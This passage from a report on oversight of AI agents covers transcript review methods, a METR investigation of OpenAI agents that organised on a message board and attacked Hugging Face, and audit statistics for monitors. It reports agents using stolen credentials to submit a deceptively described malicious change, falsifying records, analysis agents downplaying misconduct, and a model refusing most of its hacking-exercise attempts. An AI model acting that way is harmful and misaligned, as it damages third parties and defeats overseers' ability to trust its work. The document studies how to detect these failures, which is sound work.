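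UK AISI used several of these methods to analyse 6,390 transcripts, in which nine models each attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times. Many transcripts were longer than 10,000 words, and even at that length, reading them all would have taken about 4,475 hours. Staff began by reading failed attempts at ten of the exercises and noticed that some models had refused or given up. They then looked for signs of this in all the transcripts.

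One of the most useful checks was a count of messages. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, which was unusual. Staff looked into them and found that 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model had not really tried in at least 30% of its attempts, so its pass rate was a poor measure of what it could do.

Scans with a language model were more expensive. GPT-4.1 read a subset of the transcripts one message at a time and checked each message for a particular statement, such as a claim that the task was impossible. This cost about £30 per statement for 90 long transcripts. At that rate, scanning the whole collection would cost roughly £2,100 per statement. Reading single messages gave more reliable labels than reading whole transcripts, but it can't detect contradictions between messages. The scans also skipped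 the models' reasoning traces, and staff only spot-checked the labels.

UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a short web page about the same work, shows what a summary can lose. It states that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another triggered the provider's policy warning in 30%, but in the full study both figures belong to the same model. The page also omits the most serious problem, a model that refused in at least 30% of its attempts. Readers could not discover this from the page alone.

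Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts in full before building a scanner, and only the start and end of others. They also suggest closely checking runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found a shortcut. When a scanner marks a passage, reading the five turns before and after it can be more useful than reading the whole transcript. This takes minutes, which makes the checks in the first table practical. But it works only for faults that a reader can recognise from nearby text, so it may miss errors like the one in the payroll task.

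### Transect, from raw record to linked report

Transect, the tool that Pilditch and colleagues used on the 13-million-token research run, combines labels, a timeline and summaries in one report. The user first writes a specification for the type of task, with a list of possible activities and their definitions. Transect then works in five stages:

1. **Ingest** converts the record into a common format and numbers the model's outputs, so that everything else can refer to them by position.
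2. **Select** chooses which attempt at the task to analyse. By default, this is the first successful one, so a reviewer who wants to study failures has to change the setting.
3. **Scan** extracts recorded facts, such as how many tokens the model used and when a person sent a message. If the user has chosen a judge model, it also labels what the agent was doing.
4. **Store** saves the results as tables.
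5. **Render** turns the tables into a report with a timeline, short summaries and links to the transcript.

In the research run, a main agent produced 580 outputs and launched other agents 79 times. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the 580 outputs five times, and the timeline showed the most common label. All five labels were the same for about 82% of the outputs.

Reading the whole run would take about 680 hours, but the report shows where to start. The agents spent about 10.7 million tokens on writing and reviewing their paper and only 22,000 on coming up with a solution. A reviewer who wants to know where the paper's main idea came from could read those 22,000 tokens in about 70 minutes. Another check, against public databases, left 18 of the paper's 46 references unconfirmed, compared with 4 of 69 for a human-written paper on the same topic. An unconfirmed reference may still be real,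 but 18 are few enough for a reviewer to check.

The labels are less reliable as evidence that something did not happen. Only two of the 580 outputs received the label for forming hypotheses. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may rarely have formed any, or may have done so in outputs labelled for another activity, since each output could have only one main label.

Some of the standard settings also cut the text the judge receives. The scanner that divides a run into phases normally receives at most 300 characters of the agent's reasoning from each output. That is about 50 words, or 3% of a 1,500-word output. The standard labels for the other agents describe what the main agent asked them to do, not what they did. An agent asked to survey the literature would still have a label about literature if it spent its time fixing code. This is a serious limitation in a run where those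 other agents generated 89% of the tokens.

Pilditch and colleagues also warn that a judge model "produces yet more tokens to interpret". A single set of activity labels for this run required 2,900 judgements. They worry that such tools could end up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". To address this, Transect keeps the prompts, the individual labels and the links to the transcript, which makes it easier to check where a claim came from, although someone still has to do the checking.

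The five labels could agree and still be wrong, especially as the judge and the agent under study were both built on Claude Opus 4.7 and may have shared blind spots. Pilditch and colleagues did not compare the labels with human ones or test whether people find more faults with Transect than without it. For now, Transect is a promising way to choose which parts of a trace to read, but it provides weaker evidence about the parts left unread.

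### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills began communicating through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outside researchers to work out what the agents had done and why, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits.

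They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares the transcripts to 10,000 typical novels. At 90,000 words per novel, they would take about 63,000 hours to read once:

| | |
|---|---|
| One person reading 30 hours a week | 40 years |
| Readers needed to finish in six ten-hour days | 1,050 |
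| Share that three people could read in six ten-hour days | 0.3% |

This may be an underestimate, because it implies an average of about 920,000 tokens per transcript, and METR describes most of them as very long, "often many millions of tokens". At three million tokens each, the reading time would be about 205,000 hours.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. This used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. By the final visit, OpenAI allowed the investigators to process 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to feed in all 10,000 novels in about three minutes. Paying people $50 an hour to read everything once would have cost about $3.2 million.

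#### Finding out what was missing

Careful reading would not have been enough on the first two visits, because most of the relevant transcripts were missing. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the attack. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent look for the transcripts in which agents had written them. Of the 15 about the attack, the analysis agent could trace only three to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the investigators had transcripts of roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

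OpenAI then searched more broadly and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages, and a likely author for nearly all the others. METR "significantly" expanded and revised its findings after each of the later visits. The check worked because the message board was a separate record of what the agents had done. Even a perfect summary of the first 285 transcripts could not have shown that others were missing.

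#### From transcript to anecdote

For the main analysis, the investigators ran 12 sweeps over the full collection, each for a different kind of behaviour. In each sweep, a model read every transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and some random ones, looked at parts of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read these write-ups and some of the passages they were based on.

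A fault could be missed at any of these stages. If the sweep, the analysis agent and the human reader each kept 80% of the important cases they received, about half would reach the final report. METR did not measure these shares, so the 80% is only an illustration.

The agents turned 63,000 hours of reading into well over a thousand pages of analysis. At 500 words a page, that is about 35 hours of reading, a fifth of the 180 hours that three people have in six ten-hour days. Alongside their other work, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis from three of the 12 sweeps, including the one on evading security checks, and they read the results of a fourth quickly. METR also found that the reports were hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

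#### Mistakes and charitable readings

Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An open-ended search for interesting behaviour found some real examples but also produced many claims that did not hold up. A sweep for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which three to six were genuine. An early sweep for deception missed falsified records that later work found in at least 96 transcripts.

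The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent reported this without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacking agent had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were organising the attack.

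This kind of error is more worrying than a missing chart entry because it biases the findings in one direction. If the analysis agents regularly describe misconduct too kindly, reading more of their reports will not correct the bias. Asking another agent built on the same model doesn't help much either, as this case shows.

METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied. These agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the agents in the incident they were analysing. The investigators saw no specific case of lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

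#### Why spot checks were hard

The usual remedy for unreliable analysis is to check some of it against the source. The investigators tried this, but short passages often made little sense on their own. The agents wrote in dense abbreviations and referred to plans and events from much earlier. The meaning of a message might depend on what the agent had read on the board hours before.

This makes a link to the source much less useful. The first table assumed that checking a suspicious passage takes five minutes. If it takes an hour, three people with 180 hours between them could check 180 passages if they did nothing else. Reading one average transcript in full would take about 48 hours. METR included some anecdotes that the investigators could not verify because they could not read enough of the transcript. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation" because it relied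 so heavily on AI.

#### What the investigators concluded about the method

METR judged that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. It also said it was less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

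Both judgements seem right. In 180 hours of uninterrupted reading, three people could have finished fewer than four average-length transcripts. They would have understood those few agents well but learned little about how hundreds of agents worked together. People might have done better work with enough time, but they would have needed 63,000 hours, which nobody had.

Some of the analysis's claims are more trustworthy than others. The investigators had the agents reconstruct when each action happened, and tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but a few were wrong by hours. The estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack had no comparable test, but a few dozen wrong labels would not change it much.

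Claims that something was rare are much weaker. METR reports that agents seldom reasoned about evading detection by humans, but acknowledges that its sweeps could have missed clearer examples. Nobody measured how many such cases the sweeps missed, and a reader who interprets passages charitably would miss more. The investigators read some randomly selected passages, but too few to settle the question. Reading 20 passages of 10,000 tokens each takes more than ten hours, and a behaviour that appears in one transcript in a hundred would probably not be in any of them.

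## What a random audit can establish

In a random audit, people read traces chosen at random, regardless of whether a filter flagged them. This is a slow way to find faults, but every trace is equally likely to be chosen, so the results also apply to the traces nobody read.

### The chance of finding a fault

Let p be the fault rate and h the hit rate. If a reviewer draws one trace at random, the chance that it is faulty and that the reviewer recognises the fault is p·h. The chance of finding nothing is therefore 1 − p·h. For n traces drawn independently, it is (1 − p·h) multiplied by itself n times, so

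**chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p·h)ⁿ**

If 2% of traces contain a fault and a reviewer catches 70% of the faulty traces they read, a reviewer who spends a 30-hour week on 21 random traces has a 26% chance of finding at least one fault.

Food inspectors use the same formula. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from FSIS, the American agency that inspects meat and poultry, gives 300 samples for a 95% chance of finding a violation that affects 1% of products. The formula doesn't account for violations that the inspector misses. The next table does, and it also shows the reading time at 85 minutes a trace.

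| Fault rate | Traces for a 95% chance, every fault recognised | Hours | Traces at a 70% hit rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 41 | 42 | 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 424 | 427 | 605 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,200 | 4,279 | 6,100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 42,000 | 42,795 | 61,000 |

One reviewer would need 27 years to read the 30,000 traces in the last row, and even a sample that large would probably, but not certainly, include a faulty trace. At the same fault rate, a developer with a million traces would have about 100 faulty ones. A random audit is therefore an impractical way to find very rare faults, however serious they are.

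### What a clean sample rules out

An audit that finds nothing still puts a limit on the fault rate. Suppose a reviewer who recognises every fault reads n traces and all are sound. The highest fault rate that would still produce such a sample 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If reviewers miss some faults, p·h takes the place of p:

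**highest plausible fault rate = 3 ÷ (n × h)**

Reading 300 traces takes 425 hours. If reviewers find no faults, the audit supports an upper limit of 1% on the share of traces with faults, or 1.4% if reviewers catch only 70% of faults. The hit rate may be lower than 70%, because faults are rare in an audit and reviewers miss more of them when they are rare. Applying the decline seen in radiologists to trace review gave a hit rate of about 56%. Also, if 40% of faults never appear in the trace, a reviewer who catches 70% of the visible ones catches only 42% of all faults.

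| Hit rate | Limit from 300 clean traces | Clean traces needed for a 1% limit | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 300 | 425 |
| 70% | 1.4% | 430 | 610 |
| 56% | 1.8% | 540 | 760 |
| 42% | 2.4% | 710 | 1,010 |

If models never write down a certain kind of fault, reviewers' hit rate for it is zero, and no number of clean traces can establish an upper limit on how often it occurs. Financial auditors face the same problem. The Australian standards board, AUASB, uses the term "non-sampling risk" for the chance that an auditor reaches a wrong conclusion for reasons unrelated to which items they sampled.

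The rule is well established in drug safety, where companies apply it to side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

The 95% means that if the fault rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would come out clean only about 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the team had reason to believe beforehand. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) distinguish these two quantities in their review of how countries show that their cattle are free of a disease. Suppose a model either hides failed tests in 1% of its traces or never does, and reviewers would recognise every case. After 300 clean traces, a team that initially thought both equally likely can be 95% sure that the model never hides failed tests, while a team that began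 with a 90% suspicion that it did can be only 69% sure.

Finding one fault does not show that the rate is above the limit. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a European report on disease surveillance, warns against concluding that it does. At a fault rate of 0.5%, half the limit, a sample of 300 still has a 78% chance of containing a faulty trace. But finding a fault does weaken what the team can claim, because it raises the upper bound on the fault rate. For 300 items, McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces a table from the American accountants' institute, gives an upper bound of 1.0% with no errors, 1.6% with one and 2.1% with two.

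### Why the number of traces hardly matters

Once a collection is large, its size has little effect on the sample needed. *Statistical Sampling*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), says it is incorrect to assume, as people often do, that a larger collection needs a larger sample. In its example, a sample of 100 would be enough for a very large population, and a population of 1,000 would still need 91. GAO ignores population size when the sample is no more than 5% of the population.

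The same is true of clean traces, as long as the limit is a rate:

| Traces written | Clean traces needed for a 1% limit | Hours | Faulty traces at a rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 366 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 417 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 424 | 10,000 |

This helps a developer whose models write more every month, but the number of faulty traces the audit could miss grows with volume, as the last column shows. The same audit that allows for up to 10 faulty traces in the first row allows for up to 10,000 in the last. A developer who cares about the number of faulty traces, because each one might involve a stolen password or a corrupted file, has to increase the sample in proportion to volume. To rule out more than 100 faulty traces among 10,000, reviewers need about 300 clean ones. Among 100,000, they need about 3,000, which take 4,250 hours to review.

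Reading time also rises with trace length. Reading 300 Interlock records, at an average of 4.4 hours each, would take 1,320 hours and support the same 1% limit as 425 hours of reading shorter traces.

A random audit depends on drawing from a complete and current list. GAO gives the example of estimating the average weight of its male staff from a year-old list. However many men it weighs, the result describes last year's staff. Likewise, a clean audit of last month's traces describes last month's model and the tasks people gave it. An incomplete list is worse, because the sample reveals nothing about what the list omits. The first 285 transcripts that OpenAI gave METR's investigators left out about 70% of the relevant activity, which no random sample of those transcripts could have covered.

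### Sampling some groups more heavily

In a stratified sample, reviewers divide the traces into groups and draw from each separately. They then weight each group's fault rate by its share of all traces. Stevenson (2021) explains in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* that this gives a more precise estimate when the groups differ a lot from each other and the members of each group are similar.

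Suppose a developer has 10,000 traces of equal length. Of these, 1,000 come from coding tasks, and 10% of those are faulty. The remaining 9,000 come from other questions, and 0.5% of those are faulty. The overall fault rate is 1.45%. A simple random sample of 300 traces, about 30 of them coding traces, would estimate that rate to within 1.4 percentage points. If reviewers instead read 96 coding traces and 204 others, the margin shrinks to 1.1 points. A simple random sample would need about 490 traces to be that precise, so stratifying saves about 270 hours of review.

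Choosing the best split requires knowing roughly where the faults are. If fault rates are similar across the groups, stratifying gains almost nothing, and a bad guess can make the estimate less precise. The filter's score is an obvious way to form the groups, since reviewers can then also sample the traces the filter did not flag.

Meletis and colleagues describe a more aggressive version, risk-based sampling, in which inspectors concentrate on the herds most likely to be infected. In the example above, a reviewer with a 70% hit rate who reads only coding traces will find a fault after about 14 traces on average, compared with almost 100 in a simple random sample. But if the reviewer finds no faults in the coding traces, the team needs to know how much riskier coding is before it can conclude anything about the other 9,000.

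Setting a separate upper limit on the fault rate for each group requires reviewing many more traces. To show that each of 12 kinds of task has a fault rate below 1%, reviewers would need 300 traces without faults from each, or 3,600 in all.

### Stopping early

Reviewers don't have to finish a sample once the result is clear. If 5% of traces contain a fault and reviewers catch 70% of those, they will find their first fault after about 29 traces on average, or 40 hours. If they only wanted to know whether they would find any faults in 300 traces, they can stop there and save the other 385 hours.

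Allowing an audit to stop early doesn't reduce the number of traces to review when the model is good. Any stopping rule needs at least 299 clean traces to support a 1% limit at 95% confidence, because if 1% of traces were flawed, a shorter clean run would still occur by luck more than 5% of the time.

Extending an audit after a disappointing result also makes it easier to pass. Suppose a team plans to read 300 traces, finds one fault and reads another 200, which are all sound. The accountants' table gives an upper limit of 1.0% for one error in 500 items, so the audit seems to pass. But the model has had two chances to pass, and if its true fault rate is 1%, the chance of passing at one stage or the other is about 7%, not 5%.

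A sequential rule fixes this by setting the stages in advance and requiring slightly more at each. For example, the team could pass the model after 340 clean traces. If it finds exactly one fault in those 340, it extends the sample to 530 and passes the model if it finds no more. This keeps the risk of passing a model with a 1% fault rate just below 5%. It also raises the chance of passing a model with a 0.5% rate from 22% to 30%, but adds 57 hours when the first stage is clean. The improvement is modest, so a team that expects a few harmless faults should plan for a larger sample from the start.

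Financial auditors use discovery sampling to find out whether rare but serious errors occur at all. According to AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition*, the auditor chooses a confidence level and the lowest error rate that would be unacceptable, then calculates the sample size from these and the population size. If the sample contains no errors, the auditor assumes that the true error rate is below the unacceptable one.

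For traces, this suits faults where one example is reason enough to act, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring. Reviewers can stop at the first confirmed case and start an investigation. This approach is little use for ordinary mistakes that every model makes in a few percent of traces, because reviewers will soon find one and learn only that such mistakes exist. They also can't reliably estimate the rate from where they stopped. If the first trace happened to be faulty, they would estimate a rate of 100%.

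### Reading random passages

A 27,000-token trace divides into 30 passages of 900 tokens, each taking just under three minutes to read. In the 85 minutes it takes to read one whole trace, a reviewer could instead read one passage from each of 30 traces.

When a fault shows in only one place, such as a wrong sum, 30 random passages from different traces contain as many faults on average as one full trace. Each passage from a faulty trace has a 1 in 30 chance of containing the sum. Reading passages from many traces helps more when the signs of a fault are spread through the trace. In UK AISI's hacking tests, for example, a single passage would have been enough to recognise a transcript in which the model refused in almost every message.

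The rule of three also applies to passages. A reviewer can read 300 passages in 14 hours and, if none is faulty, put an upper limit of 1% on the share of passages that are faulty. But if each trace has 30 passages and each faulty trace has only one faulty passage, that limit still allows up to 30% of traces to be faulty.

Several passages from the same trace are worth less than the same number from different traces, because they tend to resemble each other. Stevenson gives a formula for this, which vets use for animals from the same herd:

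**design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ**

Here b is the number of passages per trace, and ρ measures how alike passages from one trace are, from 0 (no more alike than passages from different traces) to 1 (identical). With ten passages from each of 30 traces and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 300 passages give about as much information as 107 independent ones. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for reasoning traces, and Stevenson notes that it varies from one setting to another.

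Reading random passages is a poor way to find a fault that depends on two distant steps. In the Interlock payroll task, a reader can recognize the wrong tax rate only if they have also read the rule. If the rate and the rule are in different passages, someone who reads ten of the 30 passages at random has a 10% chance of seeing both, and someone who reads 15 has a 24% chance.

Such faults may be common in long interactions. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared automated quality checks with a thorough human review of transcripts from an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one test conversation, a customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. Whether the agent's reply is safe depends on what was already in the cart. In another, "just confirm my order" refers to a proposal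 made three turns earlier.

Of the 30 recurring problems that people confirmed, eight were failures to keep track of things like the cart and what the customer was referring to. The automated checks missed most problems of this kind. The model that scored the conversations often detected them, but its scoring form had no category for them and the final check did not use its scores, so the misses are weaker evidence against reading individual passages than they seem. The examples still show why the evidence for a fault may not fit into one passage.

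### When reviewers make mistakes

The rule of three allows for missed faults but assumes that every reported fault is real. If f is the false-alarm rate, the share of traces that reviewers mark as faulty is

**marked share = p × h + (1 − p) × f**

The first term is the faulty traces they recognise and the second is the sound traces they mark by mistake. Rearranging gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

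**p = (marked share − f) ÷ (h − f)**

Suppose reviewers catch 70% of faulty traces and wrongly mark 10% of sound ones, and they mark 34 of 300 random traces, or 11.3%. The corrected fault rate is (11.3 − 10) ÷ (70 − 10), or 2.2%. Without the correction, the audit would have reported a rate five times as high. But the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 8%. When faults are rare, most marked traces are false alarms, and chance variation in their number can exceed the number of real faults.

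The correction also depends on how well the team knows the reviewers' error rates. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The false-alarm rate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%.

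Recent work on AI has run into the same difficulty. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often AI recommendations exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated the false-alarm rate from three examples, and three of the four corrected shares were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 3.2% and set the corrected share to zero whenever the classifier marked less than 3.2%. Zhang, Wang and Lei point out that the correction fails completely if a check marks nothing. Their own check marked nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects.

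Rereading the marked traces is usually better than correcting for false alarms. Meletis and colleagues say that programmes to show that a population is free of disease usually assume no false alarms, because inspectors follow up every positive test. Rereading the 34 marked traces takes 48 hours. If four of them are faulty, the confirmed share is 1.3%, and dividing by the 70% hit rate gives a fault rate of 1.9%. The 95% interval is now roughly 0.5% to 4.8%. This assumes that the second reading removes every false alarm and keeps every real fault.

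The team still has to correct for missed faults, which requires knowing the hit rate on traces like those in the audit. With a hit rate of 45%, the same four faults would imply a fault rate of 3.0%. Edwards and colleagues call the lack of suitable information about error rates perhaps the largest barrier to using the method. Planted faults can supply some of that information, provided they are about as hard to spot as real ones.

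### Two reviewers and 1,000 traces

In *TimeOmni-o1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an audit of this kind on 573,653 examples they had assembled to train and test a model. Each example pairs a series of measurements, such as electricity use or brain activity, with a reasoning trace. Most involve answering a question about the series, and fewer than 1% involve forecasting.

The audit covered a stratified sample of 1,000 traces, with 60 from each of 12 subject areas for the questions and 56 from each of five for the forecasts. Two doctoral students with experience in the field each read all 1,000, and the second could not see the first one's verdicts. For each trace, they saw a card with the trace, the answer and statistics recalculated from the original data. They failed a trace if it contradicted the data or the answer, or contained an invented fact.

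| | Traces | Passed by first reviewer | Passed by second reviewer | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 720 | 93.1% | 93.5% | 95.7% |
| Forecasts | 280 | 97.9% | 97.5% | 98.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 94.4% | 94.6% | 96.6% |

The two reviewers agreed on 96.6% of traces, but they would have agreed on nearly 90% by chance, because each passed about 94.5%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.67. One reviewer failed 56 traces and the other failed 54, with 38 in common, so when one failed a trace, the other also failed it about 70% of the time.

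This overlap gives a rough estimate of how many faulty traces both reviewers missed, using a method biologists use to count animals. If every failed trace really was faulty and the reviewers missed faults independently, we can estimate the first reviewer's hit rate from the 54 traces the second reviewer failed. The first reviewer caught 38 of those, or 70%. Dividing the first reviewer's 56 failed traces by 0.70 gives about 80 faulty traces, about 8 more than the 72 the two found together. The true number could be higher, because both reviewers probably missed the same difficult faults. It could also be lower, since some of the 34 disagreements may have been false alarms.

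The sample's average failure rate of 5.5% is too low for the whole collection, because forecasts make up 28% of the sample but under 1% of the collection. Weighting the two tasks by their real shares gives about 6.7%, or about 38,000 failed traces. This estimate is still rough because the subject areas also differ in size. Even if all 60 traces from one area passed, they would only support an upper limit of 5% on that area's failure rate.

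Zhang, Li and colleagues were able to have 1,000 traces read twice because the traces were short. Their published examples average about 100 words, so reading all 1,000 traces once would take about seven hours, not counting the time to check the data. If the traces were 27,000 tokens each, reading them all twice would take more than 2,800 hours.

### Combining human verdicts with a filter's

A filter can score 100,000 traces while people read 300. Its flags are too unreliable to use as an estimate on their own, but people can measure its errors on the 300 and correct for them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this idea. For a fault rate, the estimate is

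**share the filter flags among all traces − (share it flags in the human sample − share people find faulty in that sample)**

In an invented example, reviewers want to know how often traces contain an unsupported claim. The filter flags 27.5% of the 100,000 traces. In a random sample of 300 others, people find unsupported claims in 84, or 28.0%. The filter flags 67 of those 84 and 10 traces that have no unsupported claims, for a total of 77, or 25.7%. The filter's rate in the sample is therefore 2.3 percentage points too low, and adding this to 27.5% gives a corrected estimate of 29.8%.

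| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 300 human verdicts only | 28.0% | 22.9–33.1% |
| 300 human verdicts and 100,000 from the filter | 29.8% | 26.4–33.2% |

The interval is a third narrower because the filter's errors vary less from trace to trace than the verdicts do. Without the filter, people would have to read about 670 traces to get the same precision, which would take another 525 hours.

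The method works much less well when faults are rare. The filter in the first section's example had 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. At a fault rate of 2%, it is wrong on 5.3% of traces, so its errors are more common than the faults. The table shows the margins of error for that filter, again with 300 human verdicts and 100,000 from the filter. The margins come from the variance formulas for yes-or-no verdicts in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

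| Method | Margin of error at a 2% fault rate |
|---|---|
| Human verdicts only | ±1.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±1.4 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction of the filter's flags | ±3.4 points |

The tuned version multiplies the filter's contribution by the number that makes the margin as small as possible, here about 0.24. If the filter were useless, that number would be zero, leaving only the human verdicts. With tuning, the 100,000 filter verdicts reduce the margin only as much as about 65 more human-read traces would. That would still save about 90 hours, and it adds little work if the filter has to run anyway.

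Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is never less precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction when both use the same human verdicts to measure the filter's errors. They also tested the methods on people's preferences between pairs of AI answers, with human verdicts for a tenth of the cases. Tuned prediction-powered inference gave intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, against 76 to 96 for Rogan and Gladen's correction. Their simulations covered rates from 10% to 90%, so they don't directly show how the methods perform on rare faults.

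Researchers are also trying to choose the human sample better. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) have humans judge more of the cases where the automated verdicts are least certain, and adjust the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. For traces, this would mean reading more of those with middling filter scores, but it helps only if the filter is uncertain about the traces it gets wrong.

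All these methods assume that the human verdicts are correct. If reviewers miss 30% of faults, the estimate will be about 30% too low, and more verdicts from the filter will narrow the interval around that estimate without correcting it.

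## How automated filters choose which traces people see

A random audit shows roughly how common faults are, but it turns up few of the rare ones. To find those, developers have a filter score every trace and give people only the traces that look worst. The work has four steps:

1. The filter gives each trace a score, for example a suspicion rating from 1 to 10.
2. Staff choose a threshold, and the filter flags every trace that reaches it.
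3. Reviewers read the flagged traces and decide which are faulty.
4. Staff use those verdicts to recalibrate the filter, by changing its threshold, its instructions or what its scores mean.

In the fourth step, staff might learn that one in five traces with a score of 9 is faulty, but only one in 500 with a score of 6. They could then raise the threshold to 7 and spare the reviewers a lot of reading.

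### Reading 2,088 traces to find 63 faults

Suppose a developer has 100,000 traces, of which 100 are faulty. The filter has 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| All traces | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 4.3% of the flagged traces are faulty. The filter flags just one sound trace in 50, but there are 999 sound traces for every faulty one. If p is the fault rate, then

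**precision = p × recall ÷ (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)**

The 2,088 traces take 85 minutes each to read, which adds up to about 2,960 hours, or 99 weeks for one reviewer. Reviewers with a 70% hit rate recognise 63 faults in that time, but would recognise only one or two if they spent the same hours on randomly chosen traces.

The estimate of 63 may be too high, because faults are still rare in this queue. At the 56% hit rate suggested earlier for rare faults, reviewers would recognise 50. At a 10% false-alarm rate, they would also mark 200 sound traces as faulty, and somebody would have to sort these mistaken reports from the real ones.

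A stricter threshold shortens the queue but misses more faulty traces. The next table models the scores of faulty and sound traces as two bell curves, as in signal detection theory, spaced far enough apart to give the 90% and 2% above.

| False-alarm rate | Recall | Traces flagged | Precision | Hours | Faults recognised | Hours per extra fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 160 | 37% | 226 | 42 | 5 |
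| 0.5% | 78% | 577 | 13% | 820 | 54 | 47 |
| 2% | 90% | 2,088 | 4.3% | 2,960 | 63 | 250 |
| 10% | 98% | 10,088 | 1.0% | 14,290 | 69 | 2,000 |

With the strictest threshold, reviewers find two-thirds as many faults as with the original one, in less than a tenth of the time. Going from 2% to 10% takes more than a reviewer's working year for each extra fault, which could still be worthwhile if that fault is an agent copying itself to an outside server.

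The fault rate matters just as much. Here the filter keeps its 90% recall and 2% false-alarm rate:

| Fault rate | Traces flagged | Precision | Hours | Faults recognised | Hours per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,800 | 83% | 15,300 | 6,300 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 2,880 | 31% | 4,080 | 630 | 6.5 |
| 0.1% | 2,088 | 4.3% | 2,960 | 63 | 47 |
| 0.01% | 2,009 | 0.4% | 2,850 | 6 | 450 |

The last two queues are almost the same length because nearly everything in them is a false alarm. If a new model produced 100 faults instead of the old model's 10, the queue would grow by only 4%. A team that watches the number of alerts would probably not notice the increase in faults.

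Large developers need far lower false-alarm rates than 2%. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to people for review. Many of those conversations were deliberate tests by staff. At a 2% false-alarm rate, 10 million runs would have produced about 200,000 false alarms. The small number of alerts makes human review possible, but it doesn't measure how many faults the monitor missed.

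### What filters look for

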